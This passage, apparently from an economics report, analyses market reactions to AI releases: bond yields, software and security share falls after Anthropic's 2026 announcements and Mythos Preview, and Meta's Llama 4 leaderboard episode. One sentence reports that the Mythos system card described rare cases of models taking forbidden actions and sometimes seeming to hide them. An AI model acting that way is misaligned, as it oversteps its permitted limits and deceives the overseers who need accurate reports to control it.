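The resulting p-value is the chance of seeing such a result if releases have no connection with yields. The test assumes that every trading day in a given year was equally likely to be a release date. A race between labs would break that assumption, because one lab's release would bring forward the next. Andrews and Farboodi therefore ran a second test that keeps the real dates and shifts the whole history of yields up to 199 trading days backward or forward. This preserves any clustering of releases, but it needs a long stretch of later data, so they dropped the last eight dates.

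Andrews and Farboodi also used forecasts to separate impressive releases from disappointing ones. Users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, predict when someone will announce the first general AI system. The median predicted date moved earlier in the weeks around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. The table gives p-values corrected for testing many bonds at once.

| Releases | Random dates, 15 days each side | Random dates, 30 days each side | Sliding yields, 15 days each side | Sliding yields, 30 days each side |
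|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with earlier forecasts | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with later forecasts | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence for a fall over the first few weeks is fairly good, and it comes from the releases that forecasters took as good news about the pace of AI. The evidence that it lasts six weeks is weaker. Across all 30 releases, neither test shows a significant change over six weeks.

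In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released its first Claude model on the same day, four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank sent investors rushing into Treasuries. Andrews and Farboodi checked whether that date explained their result. Dropping any single date barely changed it, but dropping some combinations of two or three removed its statistical significance. The falls after good-news releases also persisted after controls for economic surprises, market volatility and the tone of the news, at least for longer bonds. They were still unusual when compared with moves on days of Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports and big technology conferences instead of random days.

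Closely spaced releases are harder to deal with. An average trading day in 2025 fell within nearly four of the longer windows. Andrews and Farboodi separated the overlapping releases with a regression that assumes every release has the same effect and that the effects add up. The regression therefore can't show whether GPT-5 mattered more to investors than Claude Opus 4.1, which came out two days earlier.

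The same method found almost no effect on shares. Returns for the S&P 500 and Nvidia were both close to what would be expected around random dates, whichever way the forecasts moved. Nvidia's shareholders may still react to new models, but the method could not have detected an average reaction of 5%. Daily noise of 3% adds up to about 23% over a 61-day window, and averaging 17 windows still leaves almost 6%. If releases regularly moved Nvidia as much as the DeepSeek selloff did, the method should have detected it.

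### Why AI news might move interest rates

The idea of looking for AI beliefs in interest rates comes from Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*. (The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect what is publicly known.) They argued that people who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save today, and so do people who expect to be dead. If many people saved less, borrowers would have to offer higher interest. A simple version, leaving out uncertainty, is:

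real interest rate = ρ + γ × g + δ

The real rate is the interest rate after inflation. Here ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, δ is the yearly chance of an event after which money no longer matters, and γ is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With γ = 2, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 5% a year adds 6 percentage points to the real rate, and a 1% yearly chance of extinction adds 1 point. The prospect of either utopia or extinction therefore raises real rates, as *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the paper that grew out of the essay, also argued.

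In January 2023, real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, so Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly wrong. More than three years later, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's hopes for growth.

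Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell when forecasters thought AI was arriving sooner, the opposite of what this theory seems to predict. Taken literally, the finding means that a release lowers investors' growth expectations or makes them think extreme outcomes are less likely. The size of the fall makes both explanations hard to believe. With γ = 2, each release would have cut expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or about 1.5 points across all 30 releases. If the whole effect came through δ instead, the releases together would have lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 2.9 percentage points. Investors must then have initially put that chance at 2.9% a year or more, which compounds to about 59% over thirty years. There is little sign that bond traders believed anything like that in 2022.

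Economists have proposed other explanations, and several allow good AI news to lower yields while investors expect faster growth:

- **Unequal gains.** AI may make shareholders richer while the people who mainly hold safe bonds fear for their wages and save more. In a model by Caleb Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), safe rates fall to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%.
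- **More saving by the rich.** Wealthy households save a large share of what they gain. Caballero argues that profits from an AI boom would therefore increase the supply of savings and push rates down.
- **Safer government debt.** Faster growth would bring in more tax, so investors might worry less about the US government's finances. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron favor this explanation.

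The third explanation, that AI news makes US debt safer, is the easiest to check. If it were true, the price of insurance against a US default should fall after a good release. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in that price, and they could not choose between the first two explanations.

Another objection concerns the theory itself. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argued that "economic growth" can take different forms. If AI brings new products instead of more of the old ones, people may save until they can buy the new ones, such as a cure for aging. Models can also differ on whether rates rise or fall, even when they come from the same economist. In Maresca's earlier *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), people compete for wealth before the technology arrives, and rates rise.

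The disappointing releases are hard to explain with any of these theories. If faster progress lowers yields, slower progress should raise them, but yields did not rise after these releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the disappointing releases were not really bad news. On a different Metaculus question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, forecasts rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 disappointing releases, compared with 1.3 around the other 17. Most of those increases came in 2022 and 2023, because after that the forecast was already above 95%.

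### Open and closed models

Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, noticed that the releases in an earlier version of that study were almost all closed models, which customers can use only through the developer. He added open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral, Google and OpenAI, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open releases between late 2022 and August 2025.

Fifteen trading days after a closed release, the yield on thirty-year Treasuries was 13 to 18 basis points lower than its trend would predict, while after an open release it was 11 to 15 basis points higher. The difference between the two was highly significant. The fall after closed releases was clear, but the rise after open releases was borderline. Across all 47 releases, the average change was about zero.

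Björkegren split the releases by the models' scores on a public leaderboard, by their distance from the best model of the day and by whether Metaculus forecasts moved earlier or later. None of these made a consistent difference to yields, which is evidence against the idea that investors respond to the pace of AI progress. Among open models, it also made no clear difference whether the developer was Chinese. But in the later study by Andrews and Farboodi, the movement of the forecasts mattered a great deal. They used more recent releases and fewer open models, and when they added Meta and DeepSeek to their list, the pattern held but became less significant.

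Investors may expect open models to spread the gains of AI more widely, or to lead many ordinary companies to borrow to build their own systems, which would raise interest rates. Björkegren mentions both possibilities and does not claim to know which is right.

His estimates are also too large to take at face value. If each of the 24 closed releases lowered the thirty-year yield by 13 to 18 basis points and the effects lasted, together they would have lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points, when long-term Treasuries yielded only a little over 4%. The open releases would have had to reverse most of that drop. Some of the pattern probably comes from releases that happened to fall in good or bad weeks for bonds. The open and closed releases also overlap in time. OpenAI published its open-weight gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025 and the closed GPT-5 two days later, so the regression estimates opposite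 effects from nearly the same trading days.

Björkegren also looked at shares. In 2023 and 2024, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Amazon all did worse around open releases than around closed ones. The difference disappeared for Google, Amazon and the S&P 500 when the 2025 releases were included. He considered the share results too noisy to rely on.

### What the averages leave out

None of these studies measured the value of the lab that released the model. OpenAI and Anthropic were private throughout, and Google's AI work is one part of Alphabet. A market reaction can encourage a lab to hurry only if the lab itself gains from it. A fall in Treasury yields makes borrowing cheaper for everyone, including the lab's rivals, and 10 basis points on a $10 billion loan saves only $10 million a year, which is trivial for a frontier lab. If AppLovin's shares rise after a new Claude model, Anthropic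 gets nothing. Even if every estimate in these papers is correct, the reactions give a lab a reason to race only if its own shares, or its owners' shares, gain more than those of its competitors.

The studies also did not cover what labs said about safety. A lab often publishes its safety findings on the same day as the model, so any reaction to them is mixed with the reaction to the model's abilities. The researchers did not track whether labs then released their next model sooner or tested it less.

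Labs choose their release dates, which complicates studies of market reactions in at least two ways. First, a lab can wait for a calm week or hurry to get ahead of a rival. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025, xAI released Grok 4.1 on the 17th and Google released Gemini 3 on the 18th, and it would be surprising if none of them took the others' plans into account. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in the days of the week, apart from few releases on Fridays, but this is weak evidence about whether labs respond to markets or to each other. Second, a list of releases leaves out models that labs hold back. Gemini 3.5 Pro could not have entered such a list in July 2026, although investors learned a great deal from its delay. A model that a lab shelved because it was dangerous would also be missing, and that case matters most for safety.

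### Testing whether safety news matters

A researcher could test whether safety information changes the market's reaction by studying labs with their own shares or a listed parent: Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX, Anthropic, Zhipu and MiniMax. She would list every release, announced delay and safety report before looking at any prices. Two people who had not seen the prices would then rate how surprising each item was, separately for capability and safety. A report with the usual results would score zero on safety. A newly discovered dangerous ability would count as bad news, as would a lab's failure to publish a promised report.

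She would then fit:

abnormal return = a + b × capability surprise + c × safety surprise

If investors care about safety news beyond what they learn from it about capability, c should differ from zero. Delays would need a separate estimate, because finding a danger and postponing the release could move the share price in the opposite direction from finding a danger and releasing the model anyway. An alarming test result may also raise the share price by showing that the model is powerful, so the people rating capability would have to read the safety reports too.

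The sample would be small. Suppose the shares have daily noise of 1.5%, and there are 20 releases with surprising safety news and 20 without. The standard error of the difference is 1.5% × √(1/20 + 1/20), or 0.47%. For an 80% chance of detection, the effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 1.3%. For a company worth $4 trillion, that is more than $50 billion. Detecting an effect of 0.5% would take about 280 releases.

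Half-hour price changes are much less noisy than daily ones. If the day's noise is spread evenly over trading hours, she could detect an effect of about 0.4% with the same 40 releases. This works only if the safety report and the model come out at different times, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose report came weeks after the model. Half an hour may also be too short for investors to understand a 200-page report, so she should choose a longer window in advance as a second test.

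A willing lab could solve the problem of chosen dates by releasing the model when it liked, then publishing the full safety report on a randomly chosen day in the following two weeks. The lab's timing could not then explain any reaction on that day. The lab would still have to publish immediately anything customers urgently needed to know. To learn whether the reaction changes labs' behavior, the researcher would also have to record how long each lab tested its next model, and check whether labs whose shares fell after a candid report tested less or disclosed less the next time.

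## Software and security stocks after Anthropic's announcements of early 2026

In February 2026, while Anthropic was still private, investors responded to three of its announcements by selling shares in companies whose products its new tools might replace. Security shares fell again in March and April over Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic decided was too dangerous to offer to the public.

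### Three announcements in February

Anthropic first released plug-ins that adapt Claude Cowork, its AI assistant for office work, to fields such as law and finance (Zahn, 2026, *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week*). Three weeks later it introduced Claude Code Security, which searches program code for weaknesses. It then published a blog post about modernizing software written in COBOL, an old programming language that banks, insurers and governments still use on IBM mainframes.

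| Announcement | Date in 2026 | Largest falls |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-ins for Claude Cowork | Friday 30 January | On 3 February: LegalZoom 19.7%, Thomson Reuters over 15%, RELX 14%, Wolters Kluwer 13% |
| Claude Code Security | Friday 20 February | Same day: JFrog nearly 25%, Okta over 9%, CrowdStrike nearly 8% |
| Blog post on COBOL | Monday 23 February | Same day: IBM 13.2%, CrowdStrike and Zscaler about 11% |

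The plug-ins had been out for two trading days when the shares plunged. Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026) described a decline already under way. Thomson Reuters had lost about 22% in 2025, and RELX had almost halved since the previous February. Other news also affected some of the stocks that fell, such as the advertising group Publicis, which lost 9% after reporting its results. But the S&P 500 lost only 0.84% that day. The four companies in the table all sell legal services or legal information, which one of the plug-ins was meant to automate, so a general loss of confidence in software would not explain why they in particular were hit.

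The timing is much clearer for Claude Code Security. Anthropic announced it at 1 p.m. in New York, and security shares began to fall within minutes, according to Benzinga's *Cybersecurity Stocks Are Cratering On AI Threat* (2026). Other news would have had to arrive in the same few minutes to cause the drop. It is less clear whether investors sold the right companies. The tool was only a limited preview for business customers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity stocks drop after Anthropic debuts Claude Code Security* (2026). It checks code before anyone runs it, while CrowdStrike detects attacks on computers in use and Okta manages logins. Barclays called the selloff "incongruent" and did not think the tool competed with any company it covered, according to Stocktwits' *Why Did CRWD, OKTA, NET, PANW And Other Cyber Security Stocks Fall* (2026). JFrog, which helps companies manage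 and secure the software they build, was closer to the tool's territory and fell the most. Forrester's *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity* judged the reaction both accurate and overreaching.

The selling continued on Monday. *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reported that a fund of security stocks fell to its lowest level since November 2023. The COBOL post came out the same day, so it may also have contributed to Monday's losses in security shares.

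IBM's shares had their worst day since October 2000, according to Thomas (2026), in *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000*. Yet Anthropic's post contained little that was new. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, cites an Anthropic webinar from August 2025 on modernizing old systems in financial companies. Fortune (2026) pointed out that IBM itself had long sold AI tools for the same job, and attributed the fall to panic. Investors were already nervous. Vlastelica (2026), in *IBM Sinks Most Since 2000 as Anthropic Touts COBOL Modernization*, put IBM's loss for February at 27%, which means the shares had dropped about 16% that month before the post.

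### An event study of the COBOL news

Gong studied what the paper calls AI-agent capability shocks, meaning public news that changes beliefs about what AI agents can do. The calendar has four dates:

- **27 January:** an Anthropic webinar on Claude Code for companies that deliver software services
- **23 February:** CNBC's coverage of the COBOL news, labeled "media amplification"
- **24 February:** "market validation"
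- **5 March:** an Anthropic report on AI and the labor market

The sample has eight vendors, including IBM and Accenture, that earn money from maintaining or modernizing old systems, and sixteen financial companies that probably depend on such systems. Gong measured their abnormal returns against seven large software and infrastructure companies, including Microsoft and Salesforce.

| Event and window | Vendors | Financial companies |
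|---|---|---|
| 27 January, day before to day after | −2.2% | −1.0% |
| 24 February, day before to day after | −6.4% | −2.6% |
| 24 February, same day and day after | −0.9% | +0.3% |
| 5 March, day before to day after | 0.0% | −3.1% |

Gong sensibly left 23 February out of the results because its window overlaps with that of the 24th and would count the same information twice. But the three-day window around the 24th still includes the 23rd, and comparing the two February rows shows that about 5.5 of the vendors' 6.4 points came on that day. Anthropic's post and the press coverage both appeared on the 23rd, so daily prices cannot show whether investors were reacting to the post or the coverage. The Reuters report of IBM's fall that Gong cites is dated 24 February, so the study's main event is partly the news that prices had already moved.

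IBM's 13.2% fall accounts for about 1.7 points of the vendors' average fall before any adjustment, so other vendors must have fallen too. The true effect could be larger than Gong's estimate, because the news may also have affected the comparison companies, whose trading rose almost as much as the vendors' did. But the standard errors are too small, because they treat companies that moved on the same days as independent.

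The fall in financial companies' shares is harder to explain, because cheaper modernization should help a bank that is stuck with old software. Yet these shares fell in February and again in March. Gong suggests that by March investors had begun to think about the cost of reorganizing, but other bad news for banks could also explain the fall. The January result looks doubtful too, because the vendors' trading volume was normal, so few investors seem to have noticed the webinar. Gong calls the exercise exploratory, and the vendor effect in the main regression falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (t = −1.95).

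### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had been using an early version of its Mythos model internally since 24 February. On 26 March Fortune told the company that anyone could access a draft blog post about the model online, and then reported on it. By late the next morning in New York, CrowdStrike had fallen 5.4%, Palo Alto Networks 5.5% and Tenable 8.3%, according to Hargreaves Lansdown. Circlo reported a 4.5% fall in a fund of security stocks. Both PYMNTS's *Concerns About AI Model Capabilities Drive Down Cybersecurity Stocks* and Circlo linked the falls to Fortune's report.

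Anthropic made the official announcement on 7 April and said that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Instead, it would give access through Project Glasswing to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Ordinary customers, including businesses that already paid for Claude, did not get access.

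Shares in CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks rose at first, according to Parameter (2026). On 9 April, two days after the announcement, they fell 7.5% and 3.9%, although the main stock indexes rose. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* reported that Zscaler lost 11.4% and SentinelOne 5.4%, and attributed the losses to renewed worry about Mythos. Being a partner may have reduced the losses, but four companies are far too few to tell. The worry probably extended beyond security companies. Snowflake, which mainly stores and analyzes data, lost 11.8%, more than any of the four, and the office software company ServiceNow lost 7.9%.

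### A warning and an advertisement

Anthropic restricted Mythos mainly because the model could both find and exploit flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. Mythos had also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine, and had done nearly all this work without human guidance.

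Attackers could use the same abilities. Anthropic expected other labs, perhaps including less careful ones, to build similar models before long, and it wanted defenders to fix the most important software first. It also needed time to develop safeguards that would block dangerous requests, which it planned to test on a less capable model. Eventually, it wanted to make models as strong as Mythos widely available.

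Anthropic's own safety rules, its Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require any of this. In the model's system card, a long safety report, Anthropic stated that the decision did not stem from the policy and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Anthropic may have been more cautious than the rules required, but this also means the rules would have allowed it to sell a model it thought could help attackers break into most of the world's software.

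In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the announcement "very much a PR play" that had worked. He wrote that reporters were repeating Anthropic's claims uncritically, and that OpenAI then announced a restricted model of its own, presumably to get some of the attention. He also noted that a security company, Aisle, had reproduced Anthropic's findings with older, cheaper models that anyone could use. ABI Research's *Anthropic Announces Limited Access Alliance, Project Glasswing* added that Anthropic had a commercial reason to restrict access, because it was short of computing power.

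Schneier nevertheless thought the danger was real. He agreed that the new models had become much better at turning flaws into working attacks, which is harder than finding the flaws. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, defended the restriction more strongly. He wrote that OpenAI had held back GPT-2 in 2019 because it did not know what the model might do, whereas releasing Mythos would have given attackers ways into nearly every piece of software.

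The leaked draft already described a gradual release on security grounds, so Anthropic did not invent that reason after security shares fell in March. Anthropic could still have expected publicity, since the same shares had fallen over a much weaker tool in February.

### The rebound

By October investors had changed their minds about most of these companies. *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 software and services index fell more than 26% between late January and its low in April, then climbed to its highest level since November 2025. That recovery required a gain of more than 35% from the April low.

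IGV, a large software fund, gained 41% between 13 April and 12 October, while the S&P 500 gained 13%. But IGV was up only 5% for the year and slightly down over twelve months, according to *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April* (Ehsan, 2026). Ehsan attributed most of the rally to investors paying more for similar earnings, since software profits rarely grow so fast. Sunil's figures support this explanation, because analysts raised their forecast of the sector's 2026 earnings growth from 13.8% to 20.6%, which increases expected earnings by only about 6%.

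Security companies did far better. *CrowdStrike Is Up 124% in 2026, Fortinet Is Up 142%* (Moadel, 2026) reports gains that far exceed the spring losses. By August, *CrowdStrike's post-Mythos surge* (Vellante, 2026) was naming the company's rise after Mythos, the model that had hurt its stock in April. Companies were spending more on protection because AI had made attacks easier. Investors had been right that Mythos mattered to CrowdStrike, but it apparently helped the company instead of hurting it as they had expected.

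The index's recovery does not show how the companies hit hardest in February fared. Thomson Reuters and RELX are not in the index, and IBM is only one of its members. The rebound also does not prove that selling was foolish, since many software companies charge per user and lose revenue if an AI agent does the work of several employees. One strategist quoted by Sunil expects the real test in late 2027, when new data centers could make AI programming a bigger threat.

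### What Anthropic gained and what holding back cost

Anthropic earned nothing directly when IBM's shareholders lost money, but it got headlines around the world connecting its product with IBM's worst day on the stock market in 25 years. Any bank with old COBOL systems was likely to notice them. The falls in share prices were also a sign to potential investors and employees that the market expected Anthropic to take business from established companies. Anthropic's valuation rose in the same months, but its revenue was growing too, so the publicity may have added little.

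Such market reactions reward labs more for exaggerating than for developing models quickly. A blog post costs almost nothing compared with training a model, yet IBM's shares fell more after a post about a use that Anthropic had promoted for months than any company's shares fall after most new models. In Stein's formula, c, the cost of inflating a claim, is close to zero for such a post. A lab that responded to this incentive would publish more posts aimed at particular industries, whether or not its models had improved.

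Anthropic also wanted to sell through these companies, which gave it a reason not to frighten them. On 24 February, the day after IBM's shares fell, it announced that Cowork would connect to products from Salesforce, DocuSign and LegalZoom. The chief executive of Thomson Reuters appeared at the event, according to the Law Gazette. Falling share prices may have made such companies keener to cooperate, but Thomson Reuters had already built a legal product with Anthropic's tools. In August, Salesforce's shares rose more than 20% after it reported results and announced a wider partnership with Anthropic (Stenlund, 2026, *Dömdes ut som dinosaurier*). Its revenue was only 0.3% above forecasts, so the partnership may have contributed to the rise.

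Holding back Mythos probably cost Anthropic little. It gave up about two months of sales to the public before releasing Claude Fable 5, which thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the best publicly available model. If Anthropic was short of computing power, it could not have served many more customers in that time. It promised Glasswing participants up to $100 million of free use at list price, which presumably cost it less than that to provide. Once the free use ran out, participants would pay $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times the later price of Fable 5. The program also put Anthropic's best model to work inside some of the world's largest companies. A lab with spare computing power would lose more by waiting, and one that shelved a model for good might never recover the cost of training it.

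Anthropic withheld the model but publicized what it could do. The disclosure models suggest that labs will hide alarming test results, but this result also demonstrated an impressive ability, which gave Anthropic a commercial reason to publish it. That reason does not apply to findings that make a model look unreliable, but the Mythos system card also reported rare cases in which Anthropic's models took forbidden actions and, even more rarely, seemed to hide them. Press accounts of the April stock falls were about the model's skill at finding vulnerabilities, so they don't show how investors reacted to the misbehavior.

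If Schneier is right about OpenAI's motives, labs may start to compete for attention by holding models back. That would slow the spread of dangerous abilities, provided the labs have them, but any lab can say it has built something too dangerous to sell. Anthropic allowed others to check parts of its claim. It described flaws that the software's maintainers had already fixed, and gave outside companies access to the model. For many unfixed flaws, it published cryptographic hashes, short codes it could later use to prove that it had known the details in April. A lab with only a weak model would have struggled to produce this evidence.

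## Exaggerated claims: Llama 4's leaderboard score and the fraud cases over AI

Anthropic let outsiders check part of what it said about Mythos. A year earlier, Meta had advertised Llama 4 with a leaderboard score from a different version than the one it released. In Stein's model, companies exaggerate even when investors see through it. Outsiders caught Meta within days, but some start-ups raised money on false claims for years. They are now accused of AI washing, which means overstating a company's AI abilities or use of AI.

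### Two versions of Llama 4

Meta released two Llama 4 models, the medium-sized Maverick and the smaller Scout, on Saturday 5 April 2025. It highlighted Maverick's second place on LMArena's Chatbot Arena leaderboard, where visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. According to Sherwood News' *Meta scrambling to defend its AI after Llama 4 benchmark bungle*, a footnote to Meta's chart disclosed that the version on the leaderboard was "optimized for conversationality". The public could not get that version.

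In the more than 2,000 contests that LMArena published, the tuned model wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. It dropped from second place to fifth after an adjustment for style. The downloadable version entered the leaderboard a few days later and ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Scores on the leaderboard are close together, so thirty places is a smaller gap than it sounds. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released model 15th of the 101 models Epoch AI was tracking at the time.

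LMArena said in a statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April, that Meta should have been clearer that it had customized the model to please voters. It also promised stricter policies. Meta had not broken an explicit rule. LMArena allowed customized models, and Meta had labeled its entry "Experimental", as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out.

Some critics made the more serious accusation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, replied that this was "simply not true" and that "we would never do that", VentureBeat reported. He said the models' quality was uneven because Meta had released them as soon as they were ready and other companies were still setting them up. This explanation has some support, since Artificial Analysis raised Scout's score from 36 to 43 after it began accepting answers in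 a slightly different format. But setup problems cannot explain the leaderboard score, because Meta chose which version to enter.

Yann LeCun, a senior AI scientist at Meta, later told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder. He was leaving the company on bad terms. His account supports the complaint about model versions but not the accusation about test questions.

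### Meta's share price

Meta's shares rose 2.28% on Monday 7 April, the first trading day after Llama 4's release, according to Fund Library's *Meta Platforms Inc*. The S&P 500 fell 0.23%, so with a market sensitivity of 1.2, Meta's abnormal return was about +2.6%. This gain may not have been a response to Llama 4. *Stocks closed mixed in most volatile session since the pandemic* (McKenna, 2025) reported that Amazon also gained more than 2% that day and Nvidia 3.5%, as large technology companies recovered from the previous week's tariff news.

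On Tuesday, as LMArena's criticism spread, Meta fell 1.12% while the S&P 500 fell about 1.6%. Meta's loss was slightly smaller than the market's fall alone would predict. On Wednesday, the tariff pause lifted the Nasdaq Composite by 12.16% (24/7 Wall St., 2025), making any slower reaction to the criticism impossible to measure.

Even a large reaction could have gone unnoticed that week. The VIX, an index of how much traders expect the S&P 500 to move, briefly passed 50 that Monday, which implies moves of about 3% a day. If the daily noise in Meta's share price was also 3%, a reaction would have had to reach about 6%, or $78 billion, to stand out.

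Meta had also claimed that a third model, Behemoth, which was still in training, beat GPT-4.5 and other leading models on several science and mathematics benchmarks. On 15 May the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta was postponing the model. SiliconANGLE's *Meta to postpone release of Llama 4 Behemoth model, report claims* (2025) relayed that the company feared the model's performance would not match the earlier claims. Meta's shares fell more than 2% that day, according to Quartz, a drop that is also within their normal daily variation.

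The clearest consequences were inside Meta. LeCun said that Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI group. Meta set up a new AI lab that year and spent billions of dollars on it. When the lab published benchmark scores for its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, Fortune (2026) wrote that Meta seemed to be back in the race if independent experts could confirm the scores. Journalists add the same caveat to other labs' scores, so Llama 4 may not be the reason for it.

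LeCun's account also suggests that the team was trying to impress its boss. Meta had plenty of cash in April 2025 and Zuckerberg controlled the shareholder vote, so the company had little need to impress investors. A manager whose budget depends on the chief executive's opinion has the same reason to exaggerate as one whose pay depends on the share price.

### Testing many variants and publishing the best

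A lab can also raise its score by testing several variants of a model privately and publishing only the best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied 2 million Chatbot Arena contests and found that labs could do this. They counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025. Meta had another 16 on the image leaderboard.

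Chatbot Arena converts votes into points. On its scale, the chance that one model beats another is:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 20 points means winning 53%.

Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes. Suppose a lab enters several identical copies of one model, and luck moves each copy's score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average copy scores what it deserves, but the luckiest one scores more:

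| Copies tested | Expected gain from publishing the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four models from other companies or labs between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

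LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference between them was ordinary noise. This is true, but a lab exploits that kind of noise when it publishes its luckiest result.

LMArena had a better objection to the paper's simulations, which was that the researchers had picked the spread of the variants' scores arbitrarily. Singh and colleagues say in one place that testing 10 variants adds about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 adds about 50. By the arithmetic behind the table, the scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points in the first case and 27 in the second. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink to nothing as new votes came in.

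LMArena's estimate includes only the advantage a variant gets from luck. If the variants really differ, the best one keeps its advantage no matter how many people vote. LMArena thinks this is good because it helps labs find their best models. But the winner is the variant that Chatbot Arena's voters like most, and Maverick's long answers and emoticons suggest that this isn't necessarily the most capable one.

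Both sides had an interest in the dispute. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena needs the large labs' models to attract visitors. LMArena denied that private testing was a secret privilege, saying that it had published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer could test models privately. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models at once, it would label a model's score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 new votes. The software developer Simon Willison thought LMArena's first reply had missed the main point, that hiding the losing scores encourages labs to game the system.

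In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) examined 394 pairs of neighboring models on another leaderboard. In 391 of them, the higher-ranked model's lead was not statistically significant, even before accounting for private testing. Using Meta's 27 variants as an example, they also calculated that 27 related models inflate a lead about as much as 5 to 19 unrelated ones would, because related models tend to make the same mistakes.

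Rankings exaggerate the winner's ability even if every lab enters one model honestly, because the model in first place has usually been lucky as well as good. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this effect for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. The two leaders each scored 79.2%, of which about 0.9 percentage points was luck. The record rose 13 times in 2025, including 7 times by less than 0.9 points.

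An investor who buys a lab's shares because it has just taken first place on a leaderboard could easily be reacting to luck. If investors knew this, they would give small leads less weight, and labs would gain less by inflating their scores.

### What investors pay for talk of AI

Most companies that talk to investors about AI do not develop frontier models, and there is better evidence on them. Johannesson and colleagues cite a count in which AI-related disclosures in S&P 500 companies' annual reports rose about 700% between 2019 and 2024. If talking about AI reliably raised share prices, the effect would appear in these companies' share prices.

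Marcin Pietrzak searched current reports that US-listed companies filed between January and May 2023 for the word "ChatGPT". Mirova's *A trillion dollars race, how ChatGPT affects stock prices* summarizes the results. Of 59 reports, 23 came with a statistically significant abnormal return on the day of filing or the next day. Chance alone would produce about six, but companies also publish their quarterly results in these reports, which move prices for other reasons. Only 12 reports presented ChatGPT as good news, and investors reacted to those positively in some industries and negatively in others.

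The largest reactions in the sample were to bad news, and no boast had a comparable effect. Shares in Chegg, which sells homework help, fell 25% after its February report and 50% after it warned about ChatGPT in its May report. *A Scoping Review of ChatGPT Research in Accounting and Finance* (2024) describes the overall response as minimal and cites a study by Jacques Bughin in which only companies that had invested heavily in AI earned significant returns.

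Announcements of actual investment did little better in Britain. Kurter and Bhatti (2025), in *The Effect of AI Investment Announcements on Adopting Companies Abnormal Returns*, studied 138 announcements by 53 of the largest listed companies between 2019 and 2023. Shares rose by an average of 0.114% on the day, which was not statistically significant. If unrelated daily price movements are about 1.5%, a sample this size would probably have been enough to detect an effect of 0.4%, so a typical announcement added very little to a company's value. Early adopters and companies with high credit ratings lost value.

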